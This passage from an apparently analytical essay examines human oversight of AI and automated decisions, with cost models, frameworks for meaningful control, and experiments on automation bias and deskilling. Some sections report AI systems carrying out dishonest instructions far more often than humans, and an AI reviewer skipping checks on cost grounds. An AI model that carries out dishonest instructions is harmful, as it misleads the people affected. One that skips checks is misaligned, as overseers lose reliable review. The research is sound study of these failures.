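Deadlines affect a person in the loop and a person on the loop differently. Suppose time runs out in 5% of cases. An overseer on the loop then catches 76 errors instead of 80. With an overseer in the loop, the missed deadlines stop a few more errors but also block 495 sound recommendations, so L now has to be about 8.4 times C for the check to be worthwhile. That could be acceptable for a missile launch, but probably not for an ambulance dispatch.

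People may also put in less effort as the system improves. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) models a worker who checks an AI's output, whose effort nobody can see, and who earns a bonus for each correct result. Extra effort affects the bonus only when the AI is wrong. If the AI's error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the bonus has to be 100 times larger to make the same effort worthwhile. Payments grow more slowly under cleverer schemes, but Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on observed accuracy must still grow without limit as errors become rarer. One solution is to plant errors and reward people for finding them.

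Real overseers may care about more than their pay, especially when lives are at stake. But an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, showed much the same pattern in an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026). Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each error that got through as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine lines of a financial statement was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer almost always checked either everything or nothing, and it switched near that break-even point. Whenever it checked, it caught every planted error. An overseer can therefore have sensible reasons not to check even when it is able to find errors.

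The people who build a system or supply its inputs may become less careful too, because they expect someone downstream to catch their mistakes. Suppose an agency accepts software that errs 5% of the time because a person will check its output, when it would otherwise have insisted on 1%. In 10,000 cases, the software makes 500 errors and the overseer catches 400. That leaves 100 errors, the same number the better software would have made with no overseer, and the overseer also wrongly vetoes 190 correct decisions.

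### What an overseer needs

The cost model takes the detection rate as given. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, explain what it depends on. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that a person can do so effectively if and only if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. A stop button that doesn't work gives no causal power.
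- **Epistemic access.** They know enough about the situation to recognise the risk and to know which action would reduce it. They don't need perfect knowledge.
- **Self-control.** They can decide on an action and carry it through. Someone who is severely sleep-deprived may lack it, and so may an ordinary person whose job of watching a fleet of self-driving cars is so dull that their mind wanders.
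- **Fitting intentions.** They want to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to do harm.

The conditions help diagnose failures. In 2020 the British exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. The group lacked causal power, so more expertise would not have helped.

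Losing one condition can weaken another. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a crash, than people who had one. Accountability can strengthen or weaken oversight, according to Sterz and colleagues. An overseer who has to explain their decisions may pay closer attention, but one who has to file a report only when they override the system may let a doubtful recommendation through.

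An overseer has to meet all four conditions at once, so small weaknesses compound. If each condition holds in 90% of the cases where the system errs, and the failures are unrelated, all four hold in only about 66%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) uses a similar chain in a simulation of US food-benefit reviews. In its main version, AI flags 80% of detectable payment errors and human reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of detectable errors are fixed. One arrangement adds ordinary review of the cases the AI didn't flag, but any error that reviewers fail to correct in a flagged case remains, because nobody looks at that case again.

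Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough. In the cost model, with an error rate of 1%, a false veto rate of 2%, and errors that do ten times as much harm as false vetoes, an overseer has to catch at least 20% of errors to do more good than harm. That is a low standard, and an agency might reasonably demand more before telling the public that a person is protecting them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a more ambitious standard, which it calls synergy, where oversight reduces both the risks from the AI and the risks that human intervention introduces.

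### Tracking and tracing

In debates about autonomous weapons, many campaigners and governments call for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They applied this theory to machines and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

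Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. For example, it would register children at a target if, and only if, they were there. This is a stricter test than a good record. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies almost perfectly, but did so by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. If press accounts of the strike on the school in Minab are right, the targeting data failed in a similar way, because they did not change when the building's use did.

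Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do, and that same person also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will decide when it is safe to use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody satisfies the condition, even though everyone may mean well. Darapaneni and colleagues give the civilian example of a manager named as responsible for a system they don't understand and can't change.

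Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under meaningful human control if planners gave it a separate lane. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but doesn't have meaningful control. These cases seriously challenge the view that approval is the essence of control, but they don't show that approval is useless. When nobody can simplify the environment in advance, as on most battlefields, a person on the spot may be the only one who can respond to an unexpected fact.

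Meaningful human control also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the commander lacks fitting intentions. The tracking condition also doesn't specify whose reasons count. A benefits system could closely track a finance ministry's wish to stop fraud while ignoring a claimant's reasons for missing a deadline. People who disagree about what the system is for will disagree about whether it is under control.

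### Which cases to give to people

If people's attention is limited, an organisation has to choose which decisions they should focus on. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky work out how to choose and test their answer in an experiment. Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability that a statement is true. When it is 90% sure that the statement is true or 90% sure that it is false, following the AI gives the right answer 90% of the time. The researchers measure how often people are right when they see that same 90%. The organisation should automate these cases if people do worse than the AI, and let people decide if they do better.

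In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, with the help of probabilities from GPT-4o, then a leading model. They could search the web, which the AI could not, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer. People were right 73.5% of the time and the AI 73.3%. But when the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people were right 62% of the time. When it gave a chance below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had just followed it.

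The second stage, with about 2,000 new participants, compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decided | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

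People helped mostly by taking over the doubtful cases. Showing them the AI's probability in those cases made no significant difference. Giving them the final say on every statement was worse than leaving them out, which Agarwal and colleagues attribute mainly to overconfidence. In the first stage, 29% of the statements that participants rated as certainly false were true. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was uncertain, though this reduced their accuracy only modestly.

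Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, Sol was right 86.4% of the time by itself. Giving people the final say on every statement would lower this to 83.0%. The best policy would send people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and raise accuracy to 86.7%. Sol's true accuracy may be higher than these figures, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked by hand came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

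These results weaken the case for having a person approve everything, at least when the person is an amateur and all errors are equally serious. They don't settle what to do about a strike. Radiologists in an earlier study that Agarwal and colleagues cite made the opposite mistake to these participants, giving their own judgement about the right weight but the AI too little. And when one kind of error is far more serious than another, a different range of cases deserves a person's attention.

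A more serious problem for high-stakes use is that the policy sends people only the cases where the AI has low confidence. A targeting system working from an outdated record may classify a school as a barracks with high confidence, and nobody would then review the classification. Peng and colleagues' safe exception suggests that the overseer could instead let most recommendations stand and override only those that are certainly wrong. An organisation could combine the two by having people decide the low-confidence cases and veto clear mistakes among the rest. But a good system rarely makes high-confidence mistakes, and Yin and colleagues expect people to stop looking for mistakes when they are rare.

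## Experiments on people who check machine advice

Hundreds of experiments bear on how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

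### The average result

Vaccaro and colleagues measured both gaps with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with an adjustment for small samples. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers combine results from tests that use different scales. If people alone average 60 on a test with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.53 means people with AI average 65.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it.

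*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same three researchers, had found a similar pattern across 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, most of which used older kinds of AI.

| Comparison | g in the 2024 analysis | g in the 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

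Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis include a score for the AI alone, so the two figures in the last column describe different sets of studies. The second figure is also less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to −0.18, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual of its 54 experiments. Using the higher of two noisy averages as the baseline probably also exaggerates the loss a little.

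Relative skill explains much of the difference between studies. In the 2024 analysis, the combination beat both parties when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team in that analysis used the same set-up for several tasks, including these two:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
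| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision, so someone who was bad at judging the machine could freely overrule it. If this is right, a human check loses value as machines become better than people at the task, even if the people are as careful as before.

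Dividing the work between people and AI may help. In the 2026 analysis, combinations in which each handled different parts of a task did better on both comparisons. That fits the fact-checking experiment described earlier, in which people were most useful on statements the AI was unsure about. However, the studies compared also differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested many study features without correcting for the number of tests. In 2024 they had found only three experiments that assigned separate sub-tasks in advance, and the average gain in those could easily have been due to chance.

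The averages also hide real differences between the studies, which, rather than sampling error, account for more than 90% of the variation in results. The pool combines measures of speed, accuracy and creative quality, and many of the tasks have little to do with checking a recommendation. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI found no wrong numbers in another 30, but the researchers say larger independent audits are still necessary.

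### A robot that disagrees at random

To find out how often an overseer catches errors, researchers have to look at what people do when the advice is bad. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people advice that was worthless. Their task went as follows:

1. The participant saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian.
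2. One image came back without its symbol. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried, and say how confident they were.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed, at random.
4. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw.

Each person did this 12 times. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could mean the death of children, and the robot had told them that it could be wrong. When it agreed, people kept their answer about 98% of the time. When it disagreed, most changed their minds:

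| | Experiment 1 (135 people, in person) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or withdraw reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people who had heard the robot disagree were right less often than if they had tossed a coin.

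Deferring to a second opinion is reasonable for someone who is unsure and believes the adviser is good. In the first experiment, people who changed their identification had started out 49% confident on average, compared with 66% for those who kept theirs. Their mistake was to think highly of the robot without evidence that it was good at the task. In the second experiment, people rated its ability at the task 3.8 out of 5 and their own 2.9. A human-like appearance made little difference, since a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box still changed 65% of identifications, compared with 68% for the humanoid.

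Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that its advice was random. Many real decisions also come without feedback, at least at first. An analyst who confirms a target may not find out for weeks, if ever, what was in the building.

Human involvement looks slightly better when compared with the robot alone. The robot agreed with people's first answers in half of the rounds, and in those rounds they nearly always kept their answers. Across all rounds, participants in the first experiment were therefore right roughly 63% of the time, which is worse than the 72% they managed unaided but better than the robot's 50%. Even an overseer who defers far too much can improve on the results of a sufficiently bad machine.

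### A little knowledge of AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people who know more about AI follow its advice more sensibly. The study covered 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion from either a human analyst or an AI, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

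Horowitz and Kahn scored each participant's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge about it. After advice from an AI, people with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of switching answers, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. These rates include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer, so they are bound to be lower than Holbrook and colleagues' figures. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that complete beginners distrust AI, people who know a little overestimate it, and people who know more have learned its limits.

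Some of the advice was right, so switching less often doesn't by itself show better judgement. But there is some evidence that judgement improved too. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of switches that corrected a mistake, rather than introducing one, rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased.

The differences are modest, and other traits may explain them because knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned. Only 25 of about 9,000 participants reached the top of the scale by getting full marks on both quiz questions. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of assuming that a short introductory course makes overseers more sceptical.

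The adviser's reputation also affected how often people switched their answers. They switched most often when told that the adviser was a human analyst with extensive testing and training. When told that the analyst was still in training, they preferred the AI. Competence, or at least the confidence that came with it, made people somewhat less likely to switch. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

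### Professionals who receive bad advice

Radiologists, who read scans for a living, are a better test of what an experienced overseer can do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. The experimenters asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

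| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A radiologist who gave the correct rating despite a wrong suggestion had overridden it, so the detection rate was at least 20% for the least experienced group and at least 46% for the most experienced. The rates could be higher, because some radiologists may have rejected the suggestion but still chosen a wrong rating. The most experienced group gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but was still wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

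With these detection rates, and the 1% error rate and 2% false veto rate used in the previous section's model, a check by the most experienced radiologists is worthwhile if an error does at least about four times as much harm as a false veto. For the least experienced, an error has to do ten times as much harm. Most life-and-death decisions would probably meet both conditions. But the radiologists saw errors in 30% of the later cases, and might have caught a smaller share of them if errors had been rarer.

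The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without one. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals that did compare performance with and without AI advice. Correct advice helped them greatly, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were with no advice.

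People can also become less careful overseers when the machine is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI examined job applications less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI the researcher had deliberately made imperfect.

Newer trials involve doctors trained in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a trial designed to compare how erroneous and error-free advice affect doctors who are free to ignore it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomised trial, with 72 such doctors, of a nudge towards closer scrutiny.

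### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

Courts and banks often use software to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss a trial or a borrower will default. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) sets three standards for people who use these estimates. Users should predict more accurately than they would without the algorithm. They should be able to tell how accurate it is, and rely on it accordingly. They should also respond to it in the same way whatever the defendant's or borrower's race or sex.

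Green and Chen recruited participants online and showed them short profiles of defendants and loan applicants. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk. Participants earned money for reporting their true predictions, and afterwards judged how well they and the algorithm had done. The researchers tried six ways of presenting the estimate or organising the task.

Nearly all of these improved accuracy, so participants usually met the first standard. They failed the second because they couldn't reliably tell how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and in all but one case they relied on the algorithm as much when it performed badly as when it performed well. An agency that looked only at the gain in accuracy could easily conclude that its staff were correcting the algorithm's errors, when they were mostly moving closer to its estimates.

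Participants also failed the third standard, which shows that an overseer can add injustice to a decision as well as remove it. In an earlier experiment on predictions about defendants, *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) found that people responded to the same kind of score differently depending on the defendant's race. When the algorithm's estimate was higher than what the person would otherwise have predicted, it influenced predictions about black defendants 25.9% more strongly than predictions about white ones. People were also 36.4% more likely to go above the algorithm's estimate if the defendant was black.

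Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, warn of "an empty cycle of oversight", in which an institution adopts an algorithm because people judge poorly, then asks the same people to catch the algorithm's mistakes. This is a good objection to assuming that any human check will work, but it doesn't show that no check can work. Someone may be poor at estimating risk across thousands of cases and still notice that a file belongs to the wrong defendant. The participants in their experiments were not judges or loan officers, and Green and Chen say that such experiments are no substitute for studying real decisions.

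### Too much trust and too little

Other experiments seem to show the opposite problem, in which people ignore advice that would have helped them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to diagnose written cases either with ordinary reference materials alone or with GPT-4 as well. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

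These doctors had to consult the model themselves, whereas Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists were given a suggestion for every image. The doctors may have lost some of the benefit because of how they asked, rather than because they distrusted the model. But under-reliance also occurs when the advice is already on the screen. Margondai and colleagues report that the doctors in the radiology study mentioned earlier, who gave an AI's predictions too little weight, also treated those predictions as independent of their own judgement.

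It might seem that some people trust machines too much and others too little. But one person can do both, if they can't tell which advice is wrong. Suppose that an overseer and a machine disagree about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and that the machine is right about 900 of them. The overseer follows the machine 80% of the time, without being able to distinguish its good advice from its bad:

- They follow it in 80 of the 100 cases where it is wrong. A researcher who looked only at these would report over-reliance.
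- They reject it in 180 of the 900 cases where it is right. A researcher who looked only at these would report under-reliance.

The overseer gets 740 answers right, when following the machine every time would have given 900. Telling them to be more sceptical would make this worse. If they followed it only half the time, they would catch 50 errors instead of 20, but would reject sound advice 450 times and get only 500 answers right. But an overseer who rejected 70% of the bad advice and only 5% of the good would get 925 right, 25 more than the machine.

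On this account, the two findings are compatible with each other and with the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when the AI was better at the task than the person. How much people defer varies with their confidence, their opinion of the machine and how they receive its advice, so either over-reliance or under-reliance can be more visible in a given experiment. Overseers need some way of telling when a particular machine is likely to be wrong, and neither general warnings against trusting machines nor general encouragement to use them provides this.

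When one kind of mistake is far worse than the other, an overseer who is poor at telling good recommendations from bad ones may still be right to reject most of those that risk the worse mistake. However, software could apply the same caution, as the previous section explained.

### People who refuse to cheat

The experiments so far concern errors of judgement. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied dishonesty, and its results are more favourable to human involvement.

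The first experiment studied people who give orders. Participants watched a die roll in private and reported the result. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on up to six, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported ten rolls themselves, while others delegated the reports to a machine in one of three ways. A second experiment that let people choose whether to delegate gave very similar results.

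| Who reported, and how | Share of participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| The participant | 95% |
| A machine, following explicit rules from the participant | about 75% |
| A machine that learned from example data the participant chose | about 50% |
| A machine whose goal the participant set on a dial from accuracy to profit | about 15% |

People who set a dial to "maximize profit" didn't have to tell the machine explicitly to lie. Köbis and colleagues think that this made cheating feel less wrong. If so, it matters how an official instructs a machine, as well as whether an official is involved. An official who sets a benefits system to save as much money as possible never has to tell it explicitly to reject valid claims.

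The researchers then compared how often human and AI agents carried out dishonest instructions. They asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for both kinds of agent, and recruited 975 others to act as the human agents, who earned more if they complied. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, human agents complied with 42% of the fully dishonest instructions, and GPT-4 with 93%. In a tax game where under-reporting income took money from the Red Cross, people complied with 26% of fully dishonest instructions and the AI with 61%.

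The wording of the instructions did not explain the gap. When the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, many people still refused and the machines still complied. In the tax game, people asked machines to cheat slightly but significantly more often than they asked other people to. There was no significant difference in the die-roll task.

These results support the argument that people who can refuse are a safeguard, and they suggest that the safeguard gets stronger as more people are needed. If a fraud needs three people who each independently comply 42% of the time, all three will comply about 7% of the time. Three machines that each comply 93% of the time would all comply about 80% of the time if they acted independently, and closer to 93% if they were copies of one model that reacted in the same way. Real subordinates aren't independent, because a leader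 can pick those likely to obey, and people who see a colleague comply may be more willing to follow.

The stakes were also tiny. A clerk who won't lie when a stranger asks and only a few cents are at stake may still obey a superior who can end their career. The researchers could also make the machines refuse more often, most effectively by adding a line to each instruction that explicitly prohibited misreporting in that task. More general reminders about honesty worked less well.

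The models, which also included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, date from 2023 and 2024. Today's far more capable models may refuse more or fewer dishonest requests, so the exact gap is probably out of date. Köbis and colleagues found that GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings.

But people gave all the dishonest instructions. Like the troops' reluctance in South Korea, the experiment is better evidence for keeping people in the job of carrying out decisions than for relying on the person at the top.

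### From volunteers to trained officers

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing an unfamiliar task for a short time. Officers who check targets have had training, work with colleagues and follow a procedure. They may know from experience which kinds of image confuse the software. They can sometimes ask for another sensor reading, whereas Holbrook and colleagues' participants had only their memory of an image they saw for 0.65 seconds.

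Horowitz and Kahn defend using members of the public by pointing out that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and they say there is no reason to assume that ordinary people would do this differently. That seems too strong. Their participants got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two answers. Nobody would put an operator with that record in charge of air defence, and participants who could hardly do the task had good reason to take advice on it.

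There are also signs in the pooled evidence that lay samples can mislead. Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants did. In Dratsch and colleagues' study, the most experienced radiologists resisted bad advice much better than the novices did.

Still, trained officers might do worse than volunteers in some respects. They work long hours under stress. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that demanding situations may make people more inclined to treat a machine as a trustworthy partner, though their own task was not stressful enough to test this. Officers may also have to justify an override to a superior, which no volunteer had to do.

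The frequency of errors is another difference. Holbrook and colleagues' robot was wrong half the time, and 30% of the later suggestions to the radiologists were wrong. Researchers need frequent errors to learn much from a short session, but a military or medical system that erred so often would probably not stay in use. Someone who works with a system that is right 99 times out of 100 has better grounds for trusting it and less practice at noticing when it fails. An hour-long experiment can't show how months of such work affect a person's attention or skill.

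The laboratory results are therefore better evidence of how oversight can fail than of how often it does. They show that intelligent people, including specialists, can abandon a correct judgement because a machine disagrees. Finding out how often a particular targeting cell catches its system's errors would require testing its own staff on that system.

### Why average accuracy can mislead

Most experiments count every mistake equally. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 analysis that this is a poor fit for high-stakes settings, where a few rare errors may account for most of the harm. They say it may be worth including people even when an AI is more accurate on average, provided the people reduce the number of very serious errors.

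Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong. Ninety-eight of the errors are minor and do 1 unit of harm each, while two are disasters that do 10,000 units each. An overseer catches 28 of the minor errors and both disasters, but also wrongly vetoes 198 correct recommendations, doing 1 unit of harm each time.

| | Wrong decisions | Accuracy | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| System alone | 100 | 99.0% | 20,098 |
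| With an overseer who stops both disasters | 268 | 97.3% | 268 |
| With an overseer who stops neither | 270 | 97.3% | 20,268 |

In an experiment that measured only accuracy, both overseers would appear to make the system worse by almost the same amount, even though one prevents nearly all the harm and the other adds to it. The negative average in the pooled evidence therefore neither refutes nor supports the case for human involvement in decisions about war, because an overseer who lowers average accuracy could be either of these two.

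None of the experiments above tests whether people catch a higher share of catastrophic errors than of ordinary ones. Advocates sometimes argue that people are especially good at catching disasters, because a disastrous recommendation looks absurd to anyone with common sense. This is plausible for some errors, since a person would probably notice an instruction to pay a claimant a billion pounds. But it doesn't apply to errors that the person and the system share, such as the outdated record of a school. Holbrook and colleagues did find that participants were less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so people may be somewhat more cautious about agreeing to kill. Even so, participants reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

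Protection against rare disasters would be hard to measure directly. If an overseer caught all 20 serious errors in a test, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. To show that it was at least 99%, they would have to catch about 300 errors without a miss. These figures also assume that the test errors resemble the real ones, but the most dangerous error may be one that nobody thought to include.

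## What long use of automation does to the people who check it

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gradually takes away the abilities people need to supervise it.

### The irony of automation

Bainbridge wrote mainly about the operators of industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. The argument has four steps:

1. Engineers automate the work they can specify, which is mostly routine. The operator keeps the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, and watches the machine for faults.
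2. The operator stops practising. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. After a long spell of watching, the veteran may perform like a novice.
3. The operator also loses track of what the plant is doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a machine has no time for that.
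4. The machine meets a situation it can't handle, and the operator has to step in. The job now requires more skill than usual, from someone who has less than they used to.

Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

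Bainbridge also anticipated Green and Chen's objection to having people check a machine that judges better than they do, and called such checking "an impossible task". That seems too strong, because a reviewer can spot some errors, such as an out-of-date address, without being better than the machine overall.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had run it by hand, but their successors will not have done so. Bainbridge reports a concern that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of this first generation. If so, oversight could work well for years and then get worse as that generation retires.

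### Doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could see how doctors who had begun using it performed without it.

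The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without AI, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days with AI, the figure was 25.3%. A clinic that compared only its AI days with its other days would have concluded that the AI was helping, although doctors had found adenomas more often before the clinic introduced it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of AI in this way.

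But a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the AI caused the fall, because there was no control group of doctors working without AI over the same months. If detection at similar clinics without AI had dropped from 28% to 24% that winter, the AI would explain only about a third of the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme on January 1, 2022, which gave the clinics room for more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and doctors seeing many more patients may have hurried. The two clinics with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which could happen if their earlier rates were partly luck.

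The study also can't separate lost skill from reduced effort. A doctor who is used to a machine that points out growths might look less carefully without having lost the ability to find them.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. Across 5,013 examinations, they recorded how often doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

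| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas their own doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill may be temporary. But their result for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall to roughly 23%, which would be proportionally nearly as large as the Polish one. The AI hadn't improved these doctors' detection rate, so they may not have relied on it much.

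A third study weakens the timing explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. In 4,712 matched examinations, detection without AI did not decline, even though AI stayed in use in the other rooms. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the AI. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

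Together, these studies give only weak evidence that experienced doctors lose skill within months. None included complete beginners, so we can't infer much from them about Bainbridge's second generation. They also measured how well doctors find growths by themselves, which is related to catching an AI's mistakes but isn't the same skill.

### People who keep the machine's errors

An overseer can also learn errors from a machine. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, taught volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from images that each contained 2,500 cells in two colours. The more common colour determined the diagnosis. Some volunteers also saw advice from a supposed AI, which was right about most images but always wrong about those with a 40 to 60 split between the colours.

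In two of the experiments, with about 200 people each, the researchers then switched the advice off or on partway through. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of image that the AI always got wrong:

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then no AI | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: no AI in either phase | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
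| Experiment 3: no AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

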